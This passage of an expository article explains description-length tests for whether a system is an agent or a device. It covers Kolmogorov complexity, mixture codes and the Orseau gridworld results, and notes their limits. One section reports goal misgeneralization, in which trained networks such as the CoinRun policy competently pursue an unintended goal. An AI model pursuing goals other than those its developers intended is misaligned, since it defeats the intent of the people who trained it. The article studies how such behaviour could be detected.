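# Description-length tests of agency for neural networks: how they could be run in practice

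## What a description-length test of agency compares

A description-length test of agency compares the lengths of two accounts of one system's behaviour. The device hypothesis describes the system as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal. The agent hypothesis names a goal and relies on a planner, a procedure that works out which actions serve the goal in a given environment. Whoever runs the test writes both accounts in fixed codes, counts the bits and prefers the shorter one. The system counts as an agent to the extent that the account with the goal is shorter.

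*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) introduces the comparison with three examples. The first is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the path's shape, so adding the goal only makes the description longer. The second is a thermostat, a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as long as the goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. McAllester (2017), in *AlphaGo*, describes a version with 13 layers that learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a very long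 list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal, to win at go, takes one sentence.

AlphaGo's policy network plays at a high level even without tree search, selecting each move directly from the current board position. A goal may still be the shortest way to describe its behavior. So when a description-length test classifies a system as an agent, the result is about how briefly the system's behavior can be described and doesn't imply that the system plans internally.

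The examples rest on a distinction that the philosopher Dennett (1971) drew in *Intentional Systems*, using a chess computer. An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's moves by applying the laws of nature to its physical state, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. An opponent who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out the most rational move. (An intermediate design stance predicts from the function of each part; Orseau and colleagues leave it aside.) For Dennett, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who is predicting it and by what method, and the choice of stance is pragmatic. Counting bits is one way to make that choice exact, and the need for exactness has grown. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the intentional stance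 as increasingly useful for predicting AI agents and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either in a system.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in a fixed code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives examples using strings of 10,000 binary digits. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line program prints it. If the string comes from tosses of a fair coin, any code chosen beforehand has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits.

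The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some general-purpose language, that prints the object and halts. An ideal test of agency would use it on both sides of the comparison, but no algorithm can compute it in general. If one could, a programmer could write a program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program might be a few million bits long, including the complexity routine, yet it would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

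Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, explains that Kolmogorov complexity can still be approximated from above. One runs every program up to a certain length for a fixed number of steps, keeps the shortest that has printed the string so far, and then allows more steps. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches the true value, but no procedure can determine in general when it has done so. This is a bigger problem for comparing two description lengths than for measuring one. If the shortest known account with a goal takes 500 bits and the shortest known account without one takes 700, both figures are only upper limits, and a 400-bit account without a goal may still exist.

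The choice of programming language also matters, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant *c* such that, for every string, the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most *c*. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other and continue in that other language, so *c* is roughly the length of an interpreter. The constant hardly matters for very long data, but Grünwald warns that for short data the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Vitányi similarly criticizes experiments that estimated complexities of under about 20 bits and ignored an additive constant, which comes from the length of a decoding machine and is probably far more than 100 bits. Goals such as "win at go" are short objects, so a test of agency has the same problem. A general-purpose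 language also doesn't keep the two hypotheses separate, since a device written in it may contain a planner.

The usual remedy is to give up general-purpose languages. For practical work on the minimum description length principle (prefer the hypothesis that compresses the data most), Grünwald recommends a description method restricted enough that one can always compute the shortest description, but rich enough to capture many of the regularities one cares about. Such a method will miss some regularities, which can bias a test of agency. If the hypothesis language, the set of devices and goals that the test can express, cannot express the true mechanism, every device account will be long, and the goal account may be the shortest for that reason alone.

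### Scoring the two hypotheses in bits

A two-part code first encodes a hypothesis *H* and then the data *D* using *H*. The score is the total length, *L(H)* + *L(D|H)*, and the best hypothesis has the smallest score.

The second term is calculated from probabilities. Every probability distribution has a corresponding code that uses −log₂ *p* bits, ignoring rounding, for an outcome of probability *p*, and every code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. More likely outcomes therefore get shorter codewords. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

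Suppose a robot moves through a maze with four doors, and an observer logs 20 moves, each up, down, left or right. Listing the moves directly takes 2 bits per move. The agent hypothesis is that the robot is heading for one particular door, and naming the door takes 2 bits. The observer already has a map and a planner that finds the best next move from any square, and assumes that the robot makes this move 95 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. Encoding a move then takes 0.07 bits if it agrees with the planner and 5.9 bits if it does not. In the log, 19 moves agree and one does not. The device hypothesis is a table with a fixed move for each of eight local situations, such as a wall ahead or an opening on the left. The table takes 16 bits, and its predictions match all 20 moves, though the hypothesis allows for the same error rate.

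| Account | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the log, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of moves | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Device: table of reactions | 16 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Agent: one door as the goal | 2 | 7.3 | 9.3 |

The link between codes and probabilities also applies to hypotheses. A hypothesis that takes *L(H)* bits to state has, in effect, a prior probability of 2 to the power −*L(H)*. The total length is then minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the difference between two totals gives a ratio of probabilities. If the observer starts with even odds between agents and devices, a lead of *k* bits means odds of 2 to the power *k*. The goal's lead of 8.2 bits in the maze gives odds of nearly 300 to 1, while ten bits would give about a thousand to 1 and twenty about a million to 1. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats, of 1.44 bits each; a lead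 of *x* nats means odds of *e* to the power *x*.) A small lead in bits therefore gives large odds, but those odds hold only for the two languages the observer wrote down.

The result can also reverse as the log grows. If the robot kept departing from the planner's route once in 20 moves while the table kept fitting perfectly, the table would make up for its longer initial description after 48 moves and give the shorter total description from then on.

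A two-part code wastes bits when several hypotheses explain the data about equally well, because it names one of them and ignores the rest. A mixture code avoids the waste by averaging the probability of the data over all hypotheses, with the prior as weights:

*P(D)* = Σ 2^(−*L(H)*) · *P(D|H)*

The mixture code is −log₂ *P(D)* bits long, which is never longer than the best two-part code built from the same prior. The best two-part code corresponds to the largest single term in the sum *P(D)*, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Grünwald gives this proof and adds that the mixture code is strictly shorter when more than one hypothesis gives the data positive probability.

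The saving can differ between the two accounts. Suppose that two of the four doors lie at the end of the same corridor, so that both goals predict the same 20 moves. Adding their probabilities shortens the agent account by 1 bit, to 8.3 bits. Suppose also that the robot met only five of the eight local situations. The other three entries of the table could then hold anything, so 64 different tables fit equally well and the device account falls by 6 bits, to about 11.5. The agent account's lead shrinks to 3.2 bits and the odds in its favor to about 9 to 1, although the log and the priors are the same.

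Mixtures suit the question better, because the question is whether any goal explains the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues use a mixture for each hypothesis and give each mixture a prior of one half. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that the choice of code makes no difference when selecting a single best hypothesis, since both codes select the one with the highest posterior probability. The drawback of a mixture is that computing the sum is feasible only for small or conveniently structured classes.

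### A behaviour log or a whole function

The 20 moves in the maze are a behaviour log, a finite record of inputs and actions. Orseau and colleagues score logs. A test can instead assess the system's whole input-output function, meaning what it would do on every input it could receive. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a theorist who knows the full policy, meaning how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. This is an idealisation for an animal but nearly realistic for a neural network, because anyone with the weights can run the network on any input.

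When the test describes a log, no hypothesis about the robot can save more than 40 bits over the plain list of actions, and the log contains no evidence about the three situations the robot never met. When the test describes a function, the device description never needs to be longer than the network's list of weights, which reproduces every output once the architecture is fixed.

A function is much harder to describe briefly under the agent hypothesis, because the description must match the network on every input, including its blunders, or list the exceptions. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so specifying one arbitrary arrangement can take 572 bits, and there would be many exceptions. In McAllester's account, the policy network predicted the human expert's move in 57 percent of the positions in a held-out test set. Describing the network as playing whatever an expert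 would play would therefore get its top move wrong in the other 43 percent. The agent hypothesis can realistically give the shorter description only if the test sets a tolerance for error and a distribution over inputs, and the result may depend on which distribution is chosen.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system in their framework can be described in terms of goals and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. Even when the whole function is known, the existence of such a description is therefore not enough to show that the system has a goal, and a test has to measure how good the description is, for instance by how short it is. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead check whether a system's internal states behave consistently as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal.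 This check requires full knowledge of the internal dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption, and their definition excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately.

### Choices every practical test must make

Before counting bits, researchers have to choose the device language, the goal language, the noise model, and what the two hypotheses can use without adding to their bit counts.

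The device language determines which mechanisms the test can express and how many bits each one takes. It might use tables of reactions, as in the maze, small programs, or network weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the rounding affects the trade-off between the two parts. A million weights take 32 million bits at 32 bits each and 8 million at 8 bits each, but the coarser version may reproduce the outputs less well.

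The goal language also needs limits. If any function of a system's history can be a goal, then every system perfectly fits a goal that rewards exactly the actions it took and nothing else. Such a goal does no harm if the description length counts everything the goal contains, because its description is then about as long as that of the behaviour. Limiting the test to a short list of goals excludes it entirely, but may also exclude the goal that would have explained the system.

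The agent hypothesis has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single suboptimal action has probability zero and the description becomes infinitely long. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and in the basic version of their method they average over all values of ε. Under this rule, a slightly suboptimal action adds as many bits to the description as the worst possible action. If the number of bits depended on the value lost, a system that makes frequent but small mistakes would have a shorter description as an agent.

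The result may depend most on what the description length leaves out. In the coding scheme that Yang and colleagues analyse, the sender and receiver already share the network's architecture and the unlabelled inputs, so only the outputs need to be encoded. Tests of agency likewise describe actions given inputs, but they usually also give the agent hypothesis a model of the environment and a planner without counting the bits needed to describe them. In the maze, these were the map and the route-finder, without which the name of a door predicts no moves. If the observer had needed 2,000 bits to write out the planner, the plain list would have been much shorter than the agent account. Similarly, in go, "win" is a sufficient description only for a reader who has the rules and some way to turn them into strong moves. A short program could do this by searching the whole game tree, but no computer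 could finish running it. For a version of their test that penalises devices for computing time, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the number of bits counted for each goal, to compensate for the agent hypothesis's uncounted planning.

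## The gridworld tests of 2018 and 2022

Orseau and colleagues tested their comparison in a world small enough for a computer to calculate both mixtures in full. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in fixed places. The experimenter supplies the triangle's sequence of moves, and a program calculates how probable the sequence is if the triangle is a device, and how probable it is if the triangle is an agent heading for one of the balloons.

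### The device mixture

Each device is a table of reactions in which the next move depends on the last move and on the kind of square directly ahead in the direction of that move. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square (wall, empty, and one for each of the four balloon colours), which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such tables, about 280 trillion. Naming one of them takes 48 bits, while naming one of the four balloons takes 2 bits.

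The paper's example table describes a device that moves along walls. In 20 of the 24 contexts, the device repeats its last move. In the other four, where a wall is ahead, it makes a quarter-turn, always in the same direction. This rule fits in one sentence, but a code that lists the table entry by entry still takes 48 bits because it cannot exploit the repetition, as a language of short programs could.

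In practice the test never names a table. It uses a mixture that also includes devices with some randomness in their moves. In each context a device has a probability for each of the four moves, and the prior treats every combination of probabilities as equally likely. Averaging over all of them gives a simple formula. If the triangle was in a context *n* times and made the four moves *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and *n*₄ times there, the probability of those moves is

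3! · *n*₁! · *n*₂! · *n*₃! · *n*₄! / (*n* + 3)!

and the probability of the whole path is the product of these numbers over all contexts.

Predicting one move at a time gives the same result. The predicted probability of a move is the number of times the triangle has already made it in this context, plus 1, divided by the number of earlier visits plus 4. On the first visit, every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A context that never comes up contributes a factor of 1, which adds nothing to the length, so a short path through only a few contexts can take much less than 48 bits to describe.

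The log loss for the simplest published path, in which the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, can be calculated by hand. Orseau and colleagues report 18.01 nats for the device mixture. The calculation assumes that the loop passes through four contexts in turn and that the triangle always makes the same move in each. One context then occurs seven times and the other three occur six times each. The formula gives a probability of 3!·7!/10! = 1/120 for the first and 3!·6!/9! = 1/84 for each of the others. The product is about 1 in 71 million, or 18.08 nats (26 bits). The reported 18.01 is probably a misprint, since the posterior probabilities in the same table fit 18.08. Listing the 25 moves directly would take 34.7 nats.

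### The agent mixture

An agent's goal is to reach the balloon of one colour. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 everywhere else. Before any scoring, Orseau and colleagues solve the planning problem for each of the four goals. The textbook method is value iteration. Every square starts with a value of zero, and the program recalculates the values repeatedly until they stop changing. To update a square, it adds each possible move's reward to the value of the next square, reduced by a discount factor, and keeps the highest total. Because of the discount, squares further from the balloon have lower values, so the best moves from any square are the ones that begin a shortest path, and often two moves are equally good.

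The integral over the agent's error rate ε, with equal weight on every value from 0 to 1, also has a closed form. For a path of *T* moves, of which *k* were best moves for the goal in question, the probability is

1/(*T* + 1) · 1/C(*T*, *k*) · (choice among equals)

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* moves out of *T*. The first factor is the price of saying how many moves were good, and the second is the price of saying which ones. The last factor is a product over all moves: 1/*m* for a best move when *m* moves were equally good, and 1/(4 − *m*) for a mistake.

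In the maze example with four doors, the robot made 19 best moves and one mistake, and the agent account took 9.3 bits when the observer assumed an error rate of 5 percent. If the observer instead integrates over possible error rates, the same log takes 12.3 bits (2 for the door, 4.4 for the number of good moves, 4.3 for the position of the mistake and 1.6 for which wrong move it was), so not knowing the error rate in advance adds 3 bits.

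Finally, the test averages the path's probability over the four goals, weighting each by 1/4, to get *P*_g, its probability under the agent mixture. If *P*_d is the path's probability under the device mixture, the posterior probability of an agent is *P*_g/(*P*_g + *P*_d).

Besides the 48 bits against 2, the formulas differ in how they handle errors. The agent account has one error rate for the whole path, so a few good moves raise the predicted probability of all later ones. The device account estimates the triangle's reliability separately in each context. If the devices also had a single error rate, the 25-step loop would take 8 bits for the four table entries it uses and 4.7 bits for the error rate. The total of 12.7 bits, or 8.8 nats, is less than half of 18.08 nats. The noise model alone therefore makes a difference of about 9 nats here, more than the agent account's whole lead on one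 of the published paths.

### Six paths

| Path | Device mixture (nats) | Agent mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing goals partway | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 if goals cannot change) |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

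The classifications agree with intuition, and most are easy to explain from the formulas. On a grid, every step brings the triangle one square closer to a given balloon or takes it one square further away. A loop ends where it began, so half of its steps must be mistakes, whichever balloon the observer picks. For 25 steps, identifying the mistaken moves alone takes 18.7 nats, as much as the entire device account. The agent account of the loop is longer than the plain list of moves.

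Wall following is less clear-cut for a human observer. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the system wants to avoid walls. The test couldn't have found that goal because it is not among the four goals, but adding it would probably not have changed the result. In open space all four moves avoid the walls equally well, so the goal wouldn't help predict which one the system makes.

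The two successful trips to a balloon show that the posterior measures how strongly the log supports one account over the other, and should not be read as a degree of agency or competence. On the straight route, the agent account leads by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. On the slow route, the triangle takes 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. If it never bumped into a wall, 51 of these steps went towards the blue balloon and 15 went away from it. Yet the agent account leads by 11.49 nats, or odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The odds are higher for the slow trip partly because it is longer and so contains more evidence. Orseau and colleagues add that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

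When the triangle moves at random, both accounts are longer than a plain list of its moves. The paper reports how often the triangle made each move in each context, and entering these counts in the device formula gives 141.64 nats. Listing the 100 moves directly takes 138.6 nats. The test still assigns the device a probability of 92 percent, because its only hypotheses are the two mixtures. If pure chance had been a third hypothesis with the same prior, it would have been about 20 times as probable as the device. A practical version of the test should include the length of the plain list alongside those of the two accounts, to check whether either account explains anything.

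These six paths were chosen to illustrate the method. Orseau and colleagues did not measure how often the test misclassifies systems whose nature is known, and they left a comparison with human judgements for later work.

### Letting the agent change its goal

On the fifth path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well. With one fixed goal, the agent account takes 92.14 nats, which is 27.7 more than the device account.

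Orseau and colleagues therefore use a switching prior, which is a mixture over all possible sequences of goals. After step *t*, there is a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) that the agent drops its current goal and draws a new one, and a probability of *t*/(*t* + 1) that it carries on. The program doesn't need to list the sequences. It keeps one weight for each goal, updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every move, and then mixes a small share of the original equal weights back in. A goal that the evidence had ruled out can thereby return. (The closed formula for ε does not combine well with this procedure, so the program averages over 50 fixed error rates instead.)

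Allowing the goal to change adds little to the description length. The probability of never switching is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ and so on, or 1/(*T* + 1) after *T* steps, so keeping one goal for 60 steps adds about 4.1 nats. A switch at step 30 adds about 4.8 nats, ln 31 for the timing and ln 4 for the new goal. On the path with the change of goal, the saving is 61.8 nats, and the agent account is now shorter by 34.2 nats. The weights also change sensibly along the path. From step 3 onwards magenta is unlikely, but the other three balloons remain possible for some time. After the triangle turns round, the weight settles on green only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

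Letting agents change goals was enough to reverse the result on this path. This is reasonable, since people do change their goals, but the devices had no equivalent. The natural counterpart would be a device that follows one table for a while and then another, and nobody knows how it would have scored here. Orseau and colleagues report that the switching prior makes little difference on the other five paths.

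### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the same mixtures as part of its definition of goal misgeneralization, in which a neural network keeps its abilities when its environment changes after training but seems to pursue the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the network no longer does anything sensible. The paper's best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

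Both failures bring low reward, so reward alone can't distinguish them. The definition therefore adds a description-length test. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and if, on average, the agent mixture assigns its paths in that environment a higher probability than the device mixture does. The agent mixture's posterior distribution over goals can then be used to infer what the policy was pursuing instead.

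Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. Any accessible square could be a goal, so there were up to 400 possible goals, and naming one could take up to 8.6 bits, compared with 2 bits in 2018. They did not use the switching prior. The table gives the log losses for four kinds of path.

| Path | Device mixture (nats) | Agent mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: goes to the fixed goal | 20.8 | 5.7 |
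| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the old goal after it has moved | 30 | 14.1 |
| Capability failure: wanders after a change of starting point | 69 | 72 |
| Robust policy: goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 |

The agent account gives a description 15 to 20 nats shorter than the alternative in the three cases where the path leads somewhere, and about 3 nats longer in the case of wandering, which is the pattern the definition requires.

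However, the researchers scripted all of these paths, according to the paper's appendix, and none came from a trained network. For the training conditions, a program picked a random starting square and took the shortest path to a fixed square. For goal misgeneralization, it did the same, and only the official location of the goal differed. For the robust policy, it took the shortest path to a goal in a random place. For the capability failure, it made 50 random moves, but if it crossed the route from the original starting point to the goal, it followed that route to the end. Listing 50 random moves directly takes 69.3 nats, so here too neither account explains the path, and "device" is only the better of the two.

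Langosco and colleagues also did not use these mixtures to score the CoinRun and maze networks from the same paper. Orseau ran the gridworld experiment, following a specification by two of the other researchers, so it is not an independent replication. It shows that the formulas separate shortest paths from random walks when the goal list has up to 400 entries, but gives no evidence about how they would classify a network.

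The researchers tested what the trained networks were pursuing by changing the environment so that two candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, the network might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall that marks the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the network ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. In a maze, they trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the trials that counted. Experiments like these can distinguish between two goals that a person has thought of, but they don't make the comparison the definition requires, between a goal and a mechanical account.

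### The difficulty with larger environments

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has limited practical use. It is generally hard, they write, to define a useful prior over goals, and the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. (They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, since a group of several agents fits neither class.)

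Planning accounts for most of the computation. In the 2018 test, scoring a path takes very little time, proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps, but this excludes solving the planning problem for every goal beforehand. A computer can do that in a moment on a grid of 400 squares. In CoinRun, however, the input is an image, and nobody can list the states. The paper mentions the obvious substitute, which is to train a new network to pursue each candidate goal, record its behaviour and compare, but calls this intractable. Each training run in the paper took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so 400 goals would need about 12,000 hours. Even 400 might well be too few, because the list would have to include goals such as "reach a tall wall that faces left".

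Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the 2018 method had only been tested in small gridworlds, and they replace the exact mixtures with a trained classifier. A program draws some policies at random from all possible policies. It produces the others by drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that is close to optimal for it. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart. If both kinds were equally common in training, and the classifier gives a policy probability *p* of having come from a reward function, then *p*/(1 − *p*) estimates how many times more probable the policy is under the second procedure than under the first. The logarithm of this ratio is a difference between two code lengths, the same quantity as the lead in the gridworld tests, and getting it doesn't require summing over goals.

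Xu and Rivera tried this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was whether a policy took actions that left the state unchanged, which optimal policies tend to avoid. But the method treats devices crudely, because drawing a policy at random from the 4¹⁰ possible ones amounts to giving each a 20-bit description, however regular it is. A simple rule such as "always take the first action" therefore has no advantage over a random table. Xu and Rivera call the 2018 definition of the device mixture more elegant than their approximation.

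In a further experiment, they fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies a training signal on every token and others a signal on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could identify which kind of training a copy had received, even when the copies had been trained on a different set of problems. The classifier detects how sparse the training signal was, and treating that as evidence about goals depends on an analogy with sparse rewards. The experiment includes neither a stated goal nor a mechanical account for comparison. The method can therefore be applied to larger models, but only by giving up most of what made the gridworld result interpretable.

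### Whether the two classes can be separated at all

McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, has since questioned its premise. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) write that the earlier test assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they doubt that one can distinguish the two in this way even in principle. They doubt it because they prove that for every deterministic behaviour there is some goal, in some environment, for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The proof constructs an environment in which any departure from the behaviour makes success impossible. Each of the 280 trillion device tables is therefore also the behaviour of a perfect agent with a suitable goal and beliefs. In the companion paper, McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge that a test like the 2018 one would have to overcome.

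The gridworld tests meet the challenge by fixing the map and limiting the possible goals to four balloons or 400 squares, which rules out the artificial environments used in the proof. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework does not yet provide a way to judge which attributions of goals and beliefs are better than others, and comparing description lengths is one way to do that. The 2018 result still depends on the chosen list of goals. Orseau and colleagues would probably agree, since they call the posterior a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

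*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises two other objections. The first is that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, listing the decision takes 1 bit, and no goal can shorten that. This limit disappears as the log grows. The second, more serious objection is that the test considers only what the system actually does. A triangle that blindly follows a wall might happen to take the shortest path to the magenta balloon, and its log would be identical to that of an agent that wanted to get there. Moving the balloon would distinguish the two. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts a system as an agent only if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. Langosco and colleagues partly address this objection, because their definition averages over many paths in a changed environment, but within each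 path the test still considers only the moves that were made.

### What the agent account gets for free

The main objection to the gridworld results is that the tests don't count the agent account's map, its planner or the choice of a short list of goals, while the device account has to learn its table from nothing. Orseau and colleagues themselves note that the agent can use the Bellman equation, the rule behind value iteration, without its being counted. A rough calculation for each resource indicates how much it matters.

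The short list of goals matters least. On the straight route to the magenta balloon, the agent account leads by a factor of about 940, so the observer could add useless goals until the list grew from four to about 3,800 before the two accounts were equal. On the slow route, the list could grow to several hundred thousand. In the 2022 tests, the agent account still won comfortably with hundreds of goals on the list.

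A map showing which of the 400 squares are walls takes up to 400 bits, or 277 nats, while the agent account leads by at most 20 nats on any of the 2022 paths. If the map's length were added to the agent account's, the agent account would lose every one of these comparisons. One can reply that the map describes the world, not the triangle, and that anyone simulating the device would also need it to know when there is a wall ahead. One can also count the map once for many paths. If each new path added 16 nats to the lead, the total lead would exceed the map's length after about 18 paths.

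This second reply works only if the devices sense just what is directly ahead, as in these tests, while the agent account uses the triangle's exact row and column. If a device could use its position too, a policy that always heads for the same square would be a table with one move for each of 400 squares. The table takes at most 800 bits, however many paths the observer records. The agent account needs 400 bits for the map and 8.6 for the goal, so it can be shorter in the long run only if the planner takes less than about 390 bits, or 49 characters of ordinary text. A working planner would probably not fit unless the observer wrote it in a language designed for planning, and then the observer would have to decide whether to count the bits needed to define that language.

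The policy in this calculation is the one that Langosco and colleagues scripted for goal misgeneralization, so leaving the planner out of the bit count may decide the result in the very case their definition was meant to capture. The case for agency is much stronger for their robust policy. It heads for the goal wherever the goal is, so a table would need a move for every combination of position and goal, which makes 160,000 entries and 320,000 bits. Even if the count included 2,000 bits for the planner and the bits for the map, the agent account would be more than a hundred times shorter than the table. Only a device language rich enough to contain its own planner could close that gap.

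## Why program length alone cannot separate agents from devices

In a general-purpose programming language, the description of a device can include a planner, and the description of an agent can include a goal that specifies the agent's action for every input. A programmer can therefore turn either kind of description into the other by adding a fixed number of bits, so comparing their lengths does little to show whether a system is an agent or a device.

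### Rewriting one account as the other

An agent account consists of a utility function *U*, which scores every possible course of events, and a model *Z* of the environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. To turn it into a device, a programmer writes both into one program and adds a general planner, a loop that tries out sequences of actions, uses *Z* to predict the results, and outputs the action with the highest expected score. The program is now a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. If π is the optimal policy for *U* and *Z*, and *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

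*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*U*) + *K*(*Z*) + *c*₁

where *c*₁ is the length of the planner, which is the same for every goal and every environment.

To turn a device into an agent, the programmer defines a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the device would have done, and 0 points otherwise. The function runs the device's program and compares the output with the action, so

*K*(*U*π) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂

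In the language Python, the comparison takes about 20 characters, or 160 bits. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of agents, points out that the device's behaviour is optimal for such a utility function whatever the agent believes about its environment. The model *Z* can therefore be trivial. (The construction is exact only for devices that don't act at random.)

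So the agent account can be shorter than the device account by at most *c*₁ bits, and longer by at most *c*₂ bits plus the few needed for a trivial model. If the observer also counts the planner's length, the agent account can't be shorter at all, because the goal, model and planner together are already a device program of the same length. For the scripted policy that goes to the goal wherever it is, the agent account is more than 300,000 bits shorter than the device account, but only about 2,000 bits shorter if the device language can express a 2,000-bit planner.

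A longer behaviour log doesn't help either. In its ideal form, the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues contains every program in a general-purpose language and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*ℓ*, a scheme due to Ray Solomonoff. For every agent in the agent mixture, the device mixture contains a program with the same goal and a built-in planner, whose weight is lower by a factor of 2 to the power *c*₁. The device mixture's probability for any log is therefore at least 2 to the power −*c*₁ times the agent mixture's. This means the agent account's lead can never exceed *c*₁ bits, however many paths to the goal the observer records, whereas in the gridworld tests each new path could add to the lead.

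### What the constants decide

The two lengths may still differ. A planner may take thousands of bits, and a lead of only ten would be strong evidence. But the size of the constants depends on the language, not on the system under test. In a language with a built-in planning instruction, *c*₁ is a few bits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds that the constant between two languages can be arbitrarily large, and that one could even design a language in which a favourite account is the single symbol 0.

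In a restricted language, these constants are all the evidence. Neither rewriting is possible in the gridworld tests, because a table of reactions to the square ahead cannot contain a planner, and a list of four balloons doesn't include the goal "do what this table does". The largest lead on any of the published paths is 34.2 nats, or 49 bits, which is less than the 160 bits for the comparison in Python. The gridworld tests give results because Orseau and colleagues excluded both rewritings. An ideal test that used Kolmogorov complexity would be less clear, because it gives almost no answer.

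### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores computation, so a program that searches the whole game tree of go counts as simple. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output. A closely related measure, due to Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

*Kt* = length + log₂(running time)

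On this scale, doubling the running time adds one bit, so trying all 2ⁿ settings of *n* bits adds about *n* bits, roughly as many as writing the right setting into the program.

The speed prior is computable, and Orseau and colleagues suggest it for the device mixture because it greatly weakens the invariance theorem. It penalizes a device for the time its built-in planner takes to run, so rewriting an agent as a device adds the logarithm of the planning time to *c*₁. However, the logarithm keeps this penalty small. With roughly 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, searching every continuation of a game of go takes about 2 to the power 1,195 steps. That adds only 1,195 bits, about as many as 37 network weights at 32 bits each.

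Orseau and colleagues also noticed that penalizing computing time only for devices creates the opposite problem, because everything may then look like an agent. Suppose a device has a 500-bit program that runs for about a million steps, and the running time adds 20 bits, for a total of 520. In a language where comparing actions takes 10 bits, the same system can be described as an agent with the goal "do what this program does" in 510 bits, with no penalty for computing time. The agent description is therefore 10 bits shorter, and the same would happen with every device that runs for more than about a thousand steps.

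This is why Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each goal's bits twice, which gives a goal of *L* bits a weight of 2 to the power −2*L* instead of −*L*. The contrived goal in the example then counts as 1,020 bits and loses clearly. A natural goal can still win if it is shorter than the planner's length plus the logarithm of the planning time, so a short goal that takes a lot of planning can pass. But they offer the factor of two only as an example and don't derive it. Their experiments gave four goals equal weight, so they didn't test it either.

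### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

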